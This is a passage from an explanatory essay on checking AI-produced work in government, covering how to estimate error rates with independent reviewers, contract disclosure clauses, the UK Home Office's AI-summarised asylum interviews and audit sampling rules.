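Changes in the number of known failures are just as hard to interpret, because AI can make some errors easier to find. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that looks for mistakes in legislation, and it flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax a month. If many people start using such tools, the number of known mistakes will rise even if official documents are no worse than before.

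Estimating an error rate requires checking a group of documents whether or not they look suspicious. Of the government cases here, the asylum pilot comes closest, because specialists reviewed every summary. However, the 9% figure includes only summaries in which they noticed a problem.

Two reviewers who work separately can help estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 errors in a set of summaries, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the errors that one reviewer misses aren't especially hard for the other to find. The estimate will probably be too low if both reviewers are copies of the same AI model, and it could be slightly too low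 if they are two people from the same department.

### Rules on disclosure and sampling

iAfrica reports that the Canadian government changed its terms for bidders after the Newfoundland case. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government can assess the risks at any time before or after awarding a contract. Under a clause like this, the Australian department would have learned that AI was involved before hearing it from a journalist.

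Disclosure rules work less well inside a ministry, where staff can use a chatbot without telling anyone. UK inspectors found that some asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office doesn't permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the inspectors' survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the department's two asylum tools.

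Open Rights Group says that the Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants when AI has summarised their interview, and that it hasn't added the approved tools to the government's public register of algorithms. This removes a potentially good check, because an applicant knows what she said in the interview. If the summary left out a threat to her brother, she could spot the omission much faster than an expert who has to compare the summary with 50 pages of transcript.

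Sampling rules can weaken over time. The Home Office once aimed to check 3.5% of asylum decisions, but later reduced this to 2% and added a 2% check of interviews. The extra interview checks may well be worthwhile, but neither target requires anyone to compare an AI summary with its transcript. A rule for the summaries would need to set the number of random comparisons each month and the error rate at which the department would suspend the tool.

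The US federal government plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for changes to regulations. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that a judge can strike down a rule if officials skip the required steps. That risk gives agencies a reason to keep people involved, but a judge who reviews the procedure won't necessarily notice a poor analysis.

For the tutoring report, a disclosure clause would tell the official that an AI system had selected the studies and run the analysis. She would then know which steps to check, but to check them she would need records such as the logs and code that helped Luo and colleagues' AI auditor. A contract that covers only intended uses of AI doesn't require the consultant to keep those records, so the ministry would have to ask for them before the work begins.
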